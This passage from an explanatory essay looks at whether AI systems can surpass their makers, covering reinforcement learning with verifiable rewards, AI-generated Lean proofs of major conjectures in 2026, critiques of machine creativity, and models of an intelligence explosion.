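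AlphaGo Zero trained on its own output, as the collapsing language models did. It avoided collapse because the rules of Go determined who won, so each game added a fact that didn't depend on the network's judgment. The search also helped by correcting the network's choices, much as looking ahead had corrected the scores in Samuel's checkers program. In self-play the opponent is always as strong as the program, so the program wins about half of its games at every stage and always has something to learn from.

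### Answers that a program can check

Most writing has no rules that determine who won. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests that the code must pass come close. Developers use them for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a checking program gives each one a 1 if the final answer is right and a 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the model more likely to write the solutions that earned a 1.

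In one common training method, the model tries each problem several times, and each solution is compared with the group's average. If right solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0, two right out of eight gives an average of 0.25, so the right ones count as 0.75 above it and the wrong ones as 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, they are all exactly average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of solving it in eight. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need new ways of reasoning.

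### New abilities or old ones?

This raised the suspicion that such training only brings out what a model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k tries was right, a measure called pass@k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will almost always fail at k = 1, but at k = 256 it has about a 92% chance of solving it.

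The trained models did better than the base models they had started from when each had one try, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly all of those that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable but narrower. They found that a model could gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's solutions, but this doesn't explain how the stronger model gained them.

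One reply is that a model given many tries can reach right answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a try as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and found that the trained models did better than the base models at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand and found that most of the hardest problems the base models solved had at least one properly reasoned solution. But they checked only a few dozen problems, so their finding is not decisive.

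There is also some direct evidence of new abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the ProRL project, in which the range of problems a model could solve kept growing on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others. Yuan and colleagues taught models to carry out two operations separately, without showing them how to apply one to the result of the other. The models learned to do this through reinforcement learning and could then use the skill in new settings.

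Results from late 2026 mostly favour the sceptics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change was in how often the model finished within the limit. Where it had enough tokens, the improvement came from being right more often on problems it could already solve. On each of the four problem sets, the share of problems that only the trained model could solve exceeded the share that only the starting model could solve by at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that seemed to be new successes, and only 3.5% held up. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

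All 20 of Yang's models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they started from models that had already learned from the reasoning of stronger ones. The main physics set included only problems that a model from another of Yang's experiments could already solve at least sometimes, which left less room for new successes. Yang also tested 671 physics problems without this filter. The result is good evidence about published training recipes, but weaker evidence about what much longer training could do for a much larger model.

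Saying that an ability was "already there" before training can also be misleading, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. In that strict sense, training can never add anything. The same was true of AlphaGo Zero, whose untrained network gave some probability to every winning move, yet it clearly learned about Go. Suppose that a proof takes 200 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will write the whole proof about once in 1.4 billion tries, which is too rare for anyone to use. If training raises the figure for each step to 99%, the model will succeed about once in seven or eight tries, so training has made the ability usable even if someone describes this as bringing out an existing ability.

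Yue and colleagues' finding is more interesting than the strict claim because their base models succeeded within a few hundred tries, which is practical for a developer. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a plausible way to reconcile the results. Qu asks whether a model, before training, can carry out each step of a solution separately and whether it ever produces a whole solution within a realistic number of tries. If it can do both, training mostly makes it more reliable. If it knows the steps but hardly ever combines them, training can teach it something new, but only if it sometimes succeeds by chance. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs to learn them another way first.

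Qu tried this with three small language models on artificial tasks. Some could do every step reliably but still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. After seeing a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, they improved a great deal. Self-play automatically gives a program problems of the right difficulty, but in mathematics a person or another program has to choose them.

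### Where each route runs out

Voting works only when many sources make different mistakes and the right answer is the most common one. Nearly every physicist in 1917, including Einstein, thought the universe was static, so a model that averaged their opinions would have been wrong too. Combining what specialists know avoids part of this problem, as long as people write more about what they know than about what they don't, but somebody must still have known each piece.

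A model that learns to predict text can learn things nobody knew, but only if the text records how the world behaved. If no doctor writes down that the patients are bat farmers, the model can't learn that it matters. The text must also contain a pattern that the model can find with the computation it has. It could find one in the case notes, but not in the list of primes.

Learning from results has no obvious ceiling at human level, but it needs a quick, reliable way to check answers and an occasional success to start from. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and learned the result of each, whereas a company testing a new drug may wait years for one result. What a model learns this way may also not carry over to other subjects. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model could learn the intended strategy for one kind of problem but use a brittle substitute for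 another.

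## Where have machines outdone their makers, and where have they not?

If machines learn best where answers are easy to check, mathematics should suit them. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved means what mathematicians intended, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of several results that people had been trying to prove for years, one of them since 1859.

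### Three proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a singularity, in which a fluid that starts out smooth speeds up without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. OpenAI answered it in September with a proof that singularities can occur, and explained in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) how its system found the proof:

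1. On September 1, researchers set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. They asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, by finding a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.
3. The researchers took agents off the other prize problems, moved them to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
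4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used another AI program to collect each group's most useful insights, and passed these on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, spent another 17 hours writing and checking it in Lean.

The agents on this problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly a million books' worth of text. The singularity they found is a whirlpool that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. One official version of the problem allows such a force. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

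The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on for about six weeks with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from the negative even numbers, lie on one straight line. The zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments.

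Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Volunteers ran it through several independent checkers, and the next day the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof has since shrunk to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in an extremely compressed version.

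The third result, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, is about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, and we count how many times it reads a bit. If a quantum computer makes T reads, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read that bit, find the next influential one, and go on until the remaining bits hardly matter. On most strings it would reach the same answer as the quantum computer without vastly more reads.

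Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the new proof shows some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree. With 10 quantum reads, d is at most 20, so the minimum influence is about one in 64 million, and it doesn't shrink as the string gets longer.

A startup called Physical Superintelligence announced the proof on November 6. Its research system runs an unreleased Anthropic model. David Turturean built the system, set the problem and checked the results. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have understood the argument and written an exposition. Aaronson had not yet understood it when he wrote about it, and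 he remarked that he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

### Counting the successes and the failures

Three famous proofs could be lucky successes among many attempts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, some by AI alone and some by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were solved in all of 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

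Several of the best-known AI results, including the one on Navier–Stokes, are counterexamples, in which one strange case refutes a general claim. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI mainly tries strange cases until one works.

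Failures are harder to count, because companies rarely publish them. On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 of the about 4,000 long-standing problems it had given its agents, a success rate of 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not said which problems the system failed to solve. Only 127 of the solutions came with Lean code. The three manuscripts OpenAI has withdrawn, out of 722, all lacked Lean proofs.

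People had failed at these problems too, so a failure rate of 91% doesn't show that the system is worse at them than people are. OpenAI also wasn't trying very hard. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that it used a single prompt for most problems and that an average solution took about three hours' worth of computing. The released solutions are therefore better evidence of what the system could do with little effort than of what it couldn't do at all.

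### One maker, a team, or everyone

Alpöge, a professional mathematician, works for the company that makes Claude. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he doesn't yet understand all the arguments in the proof. Samuel's checkers program outdid Samuel in the same way, but Alpöge was outdone in a field where he is an expert.

OpenAI's researchers chose the problem, moved agents around and passed on the agents' intermediate results. The researchers don't report contributing any mathematical ideas. On that evidence, the system did better at proving theorems than its whole team.

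The AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem drew heavily on human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built singularities by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution on its own. By 2023 they had used this method to prove that a version of the Euler equations has singularities. But adding up the layers produced an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the prize rules require a smooth one. The AI systems got past that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

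Every mathematician starts from other people's work, so the machines' reliance on it doesn't show that they are inferior. But it does make them hard to compare with humanity as a whole. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved his conjecture given some more years. By the time Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, though it still had gaps. No one can show that any of these problems would have stayed unsolved without machines.

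Speed and number make a strong case for superhuman ability. Thirty-two of the leading problems were solved in half a year, sixteen times the rate of the best earlier year. But people chose the problems, directed much of the work and built Mathlib. The count compares mathematicians who have AI with mathematicians who had little or none, and it doesn't show how the machines would do if nobody told them what to prove.

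### Solving problems and inventing theories

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, thinks that the AI results are impressive but that people draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. Mathematicians use proof to validate discoveries, he says, and the creative part is finding the concepts that make sense of those discoveries.

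His best example is from the nineteenth century. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries of an equation's solutions and explained when it can be solved this way. Abel had already settled the question, but mathematicians have mostly forgotten his proof, while Galois's theory changed algebra and spread through mathematics and science.

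Klainerman argues that famous open problems suit AI because people have already framed the question, developed the relevant concepts and published many of the methods. He is unimpressed by the Navier–Stokes result for the same reason. It also relies on a specially designed force, and he thinks the whirlpool is too unphysical to teach us much about real fluids. He would rather know whether fluids always stay smooth apart from some exceptional starting conditions, which he says is still far beyond both people and AI.

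Klainerman also makes a more general argument about training, which improves a system's performance on an objective that people supply, such as predicting the next token. He asks what objective could have led to the discovery of calculus or evolution, and "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" He argues that language models learn from finished work, which leaves out the thinking that produced it. He also says human intelligence includes taste, emotion and the experience of living in a body, as well as abilities that tests mostly ignore, such as choosing worthwhile goals, knowing when to give up on one, and noticing when a problem's assumptions are the real obstacle.

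AlphaZero far surpasses its engineers at chess and Go, but he doesn't accept that this alone makes it more intelligent than they are, because it improved within a framework they had designed. He doubts that better components add up to a machine that keeps improving by itself. He compares AI developers to biologists, who can make many of the parts of a cell but can't assemble a living one from simple chemicals.

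Klainerman is right about AlphaZero if "more intelligent" means better at many things, since its engineers are better at everything except the games it plays. His argument about objectives is less convincing. Evolution selected people's ancestors for leaving offspring, yet people went on to invent calculus, so a simple objective can produce abilities that nobody would guess from it. His point about finished work applies only partly to recent systems, because some of them also learn from their own attempts at problems, as he mentions in a note.

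The distinction between Abel and Galois is a good one, but very few people meet the standard it sets. Most mathematicians never create a new theory, and neither do most AI developers. A machine that could only solve problems posed by others would fall short of humanity as a whole, which produced Galois, but not of most individuals.

Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, both at producing proofs and at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. He made this prediction at the end of his prize lecture for the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, which he won in July 2026. He told a reporter he was "quite confident" that AI would soon surpass what professional mathematicians now do, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He had just announced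 that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. He objects to Tsimerman's description of mathematics as a closed system, since mathematicians keep getting questions from physics and other sciences that they would not have thought of themselves. So far, the part of the prediction about proofs has held up better than Klainerman's doubts. In October he wrote that leaving theorem proving entirely to AI was still far from reality, and the Riemann proof arrived a few weeks later. The real disagreement is over conjectures and definitions, for which there is less evidence.

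### Have machines had new ideas?

The clearest case comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and strong human players don't. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers searched these numbers for patterns that distinguish the lines of play it preferred from those it considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples.

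Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice alone. Still, the study is good evidence that AlphaZero had ideas that its makers had not put in, that were new even to some of the best players in the world, and that people could learn. AlphaZero found these ideas because they helped it win, without being given an objective for finding concepts.

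Chess has fixed rules, and Klainerman could fairly say that AlphaZero worked only within the rules it was given. Mathematics is a better test of his argument. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). Klainerman thinks the ideas in a proof matter more than the result, and this proof was valuable by that standard.

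The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture extends earlier work by several mathematicians, but its key step is a new inequality. The system derived the inequality by pairing strings of bits, using determinants (numbers calculated from square tables of numbers) to construct the pairing.

Other results are less original. In October, OpenAI's system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that this proof uses many things people had toyed with but not managed to put together. At first glance, the proof of the full hypothesis struck him as completely different.

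That proof may turn out to be the most informative. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude's 17 million lines almost certainly contain one or the other. But the Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so nobody can say how much of it is new or whether Claude came up with the new ideas.

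Machines have therefore produced new techniques rather than only recombining what was in the textbooks, but none has yet produced anything like Galois's theory. It is early to count this as a shortcoming, since these proofs are only months old and most mathematicians didn't recognize the value of Galois's work until decades after his death.

AI could make such theories rarer. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies could shut down lines of inquiry early without creating new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter. Their complaint is mainly about how companies use the systems, and it would still apply if the systems could do more.

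### Tasks that no program can check

Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a definition is worth making. Klainerman's distinction is therefore close to the one between verifiable and open-ended tasks, which applies well beyond mathematics. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. We would expect this from reinforcement learning, because it relies on feedback and it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good one.

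Compressed sensing is the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build a picture from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026) argues that today's AI could have sped up its invention but most likely would not have come up with it alone, because the inventors first had to ask the right questions. This is an experienced mathematician's judgment, and nobody has tested it.

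One reason to expect slower progress in physics is that only experiments can decide between equally consistent theories. Failures at open-ended science are a weaker reason. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to make a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. That is about a three-hundredth of what the agents used on Navier–Stokes, and physicists have failed at the same task for much longer.

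Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgment more directly in *TASTE* (2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing would do at least as well as the best model about one time in 25, so even that model may have had little ability to tell the proposals apart.

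Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of being right, since the experts may share some mistakes. But a model with better judgment than the experts should at least agree with them on the easy cases. On this evidence, a model is a worse judge of safety research than a single competent person, let alone the team that built it.

Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described an unsuccessful attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, and in November AI proved it. Over the same three months, the models showed no improvement at choosing the better proposal.

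## If machines can outdo their makers, does an intelligence explosion follow?

The argument against superintelligence is that no machine can be more intelligent than its makers, so no machine can begin a chain of ever better machines. Machines have now outdone their makers at several demanding tasks, so the conclusion needs other support. It could still be true, because a machine might surpass its makers and then be unable to improve much further.

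### Good's argument and Chalmers's

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the best-known argument that such a chain would begin. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then argued:

1. Designing machines is one of those activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
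3. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good accepted a mild form of the understanding argument, since he thought people would need to learn more about the brain, human thought or both before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. He also guessed, correctly so far, that the most capable machines would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

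The second step compares the machine with people, but an explosion requires each machine to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer can go beyond that limit, and so can design something better than itself. His full argument has three premises:

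1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" means within decades, and he allows centuries for the first premise. He adds the condition that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. A nuclear war might stop them, or they might decide not to build the next machine, which he considers the most likely obstacle.

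The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since 49 generations at 10% each are enough for a hundredfold increase.

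His evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one example from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also concerns design skill, and someone could have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

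### Does the chain need understanding?

The simulation argument doesn't affect any of these premises if intelligence means performance. Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. He also gives a version of the explosion argument that avoids the word "intelligence". This version assumes one ability, G, that helps a machine create machines with more of G, and another ability, H, that we care about and that rises with G. For example, G could be programming and H scientific reasoning.

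A better chip layout or training method is just as useful to the next machine if a "mere model" of an engineer found it. Someone defending the conclusion of the simulation argument would therefore do better to deny the proportionality thesis. They could argue that design beyond a certain point requires understanding, so machines without it will make smaller and smaller gains. Experiments can test this claim because it is about performance. Language models' poor results at choosing between research proposals give it some support. The fact that simulated storms aren't wet doesn't support it, and neither does Alexander's theorem, which limits the designs a designer can vouch for, not how well they perform.

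### A simple growth equation

Let I be a machine's intelligence, with its maker's level set at 1, and suppose that

rate of improvement = c × I^k

Here c is the rate at the start, and k measures how strongly the rate depends on the designer's intelligence. The table uses c = 0.1 a year.

| k | Effect of doubling I on the rate | Level after 10 years | Level after 19 years | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
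| 0.5 | 1.41 times as fast | 2.25 | 3.8 | 612 |
| 1 | Twice as fast | 2.72 | 6.7 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as fast | 4 | 400 | 19.4 |

The machine surpasses its maker immediately in every row, but how its growth changes after that depends on k. When k is 0.5, growth slows from 10% a year to under 2% after a century. When k is 1, it stays at 10%. When k is 1.5, growth speeds up until the level becomes infinite at year 20.

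The starting rate matters too. If c were 100 times as large, a machine with k = 0.5 would reach 1,000 in about six years. Most people would call that an explosion, even though the percentage growth rate would be falling throughout.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how k can rise above 1 when machines take over the research. He starts from a standard economic model of discovery:

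rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent of A, k, is 1 − β, which is below 1. But if AI does the research, a more efficient AI supplies more labour from the same computers, so L rises in proportion to A and k becomes 1 + λ − β. If, for example, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, k is 0.6 while people do the research and 1.3 once machines do.

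In this version, A measures how cheaply an AI runs, not how clever it is, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. A measure of intelligence itself is harder to choose, and k depends on the choice. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the middle row of the table would have k = 0.

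### Limits and delays

Hardly anyone expects a machine's intelligence to become infinite. When a model predicts infinity, Ord takes it as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that point. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to two thousand years of population figures. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Thorstad cites a 2019 projection in which the population instead levels off at around 11 billion.

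Machine intelligence could level off as well, but that would prevent superintelligence only if the limit were close to human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible intelligence. Walsh agrees that we have no reason to think people are near the limit, but sees little reason to assume the limit is far above us.

The equation also assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system first, which can take months. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the machine in the table's last row could improve itself only once a year, its level in year 20 would be about 53 instead of infinite. Its growth would still be explosive despite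 the delay, taking it to about 5,900 by year 25.

### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

In 2016, Walsh expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth would follow. One of his strongest reasons is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this did not improve the method used to train them. Researchers had to improve that method themselves. Similarly, people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

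Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. It would then do its job more quickly, but it would be no better at finding ways to speed programs up.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people in every domain, including AI research. He still says this is probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion, because nobody knows how much improvement is possible. His reply also hardly applies to the earlier stages of the chain, when a machine may be superhuman at mathematics but poor at choosing what to study. Walsh's example is out of date, though. Developers now use AI to write code for new AI systems, so skill at programming,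 an ordinary task, does contribute to improving AI.

Walsh also argues that returns may diminish. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, a machine can improve forever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up to any amount, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That is true, but this series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. If each generation took a month, the machine would need about a thousand years to become ten times as intelligent as it started, which is too slow to be an explosion.

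Walsh also doesn't think that speed can replace intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. But speed would matter for a machine that was already as good as a human AI researcher, even if it gained no new abilities. If it thought 100 times as fast as a human, it could do a century's worth of human thinking in a year.

Some problems would remain too hard for any machine. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with each item added to it, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve every problem, and that plenty of solvable ones exist at every level of difficulty.

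### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad gives evidence that research usually gets harder as it goes on. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that the cause lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face the same difficulty.

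His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep up this pace grew 18-fold. But doubling every two years for that long multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If chips did the research, the workforce might have grown in proportion to the transistors, which is far more than 18-fold. So ideas can get much harder to find while k stays above 1. The comparison overstates the case for machines, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much useful research, and chip factories cost billions of dollars.

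Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. This reply doesn't apply to some of his other examples, such as weather forecasting.

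His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If machines did nine-tenths of a job instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part could be gathering data, running experiments or waiting for computers.

### Data and experiments

A machine can't avoid the need for real-world data by practising in a simulated world. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Timothy Lee argues that building an accurate simulation requires a lot of that data. By 2021, the software of the driverless-car company Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation, but Waymo could make the simulator realistic only because it had collected data from 20 million miles on real roads. Similarly, engineers can't simulate all the ways a rocket might fail until they know what those ways are. If nobody has thought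 about fuel sloshing in the tank, a rocket that flies perfectly in simulation may veer off course when it is launched.

Lee contrasts this with chess, where a program that wins on a computer has won the real game. Much AI research is like chess in this respect, because when a program trains a small neural network to test an idea, the network and the result are real. Lee's objection is therefore stronger against rapid progress in rocketry than in AI. In Chalmers's terms, the ability to design AI might explode while other abilities we care about lag behind, because they depend on slow experiments.

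*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models how far intelligence can speed up experimental work. A researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability b, and otherwise picks one at random, which is productive with probability r. The chance of picking a productive hypothesis is then b + (1 − b) × r. If r is 0.1, a researcher with b = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with b = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better researcher is about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times, however rare productive hypotheses become.

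The cap follows from the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis, not the length of the test. A brilliant researcher might also invent a quicker test, run many tests at once or think of hypotheses that weren't on the list. But some tests, like long drug trials, can't be sped up much. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, where tests are quick.

### Computing power

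Digital experiments still need computers. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra computers, most of them might have to wait to use one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, using data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

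The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if researchers can readily replace computing power and below 1 if progress needs both. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58 when they measured the total computing power used for research. Their estimate fell to about zero when they instead measured how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments. In that case, replacing people with machines would not raise k, and an explosion would occur only if ideas got easier to find.

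Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right. They had only 27 data points, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI could set off an explosion with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. He separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks. He calculates a return for each, roughly the number of times it doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. An explosion requires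 both returns to be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates from recent trends a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. That share rose from zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

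Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not what they would need to train new systems and run experiments. If the less favourable of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is right, a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even where the model predicts one.

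## How far do machines improve machines today?

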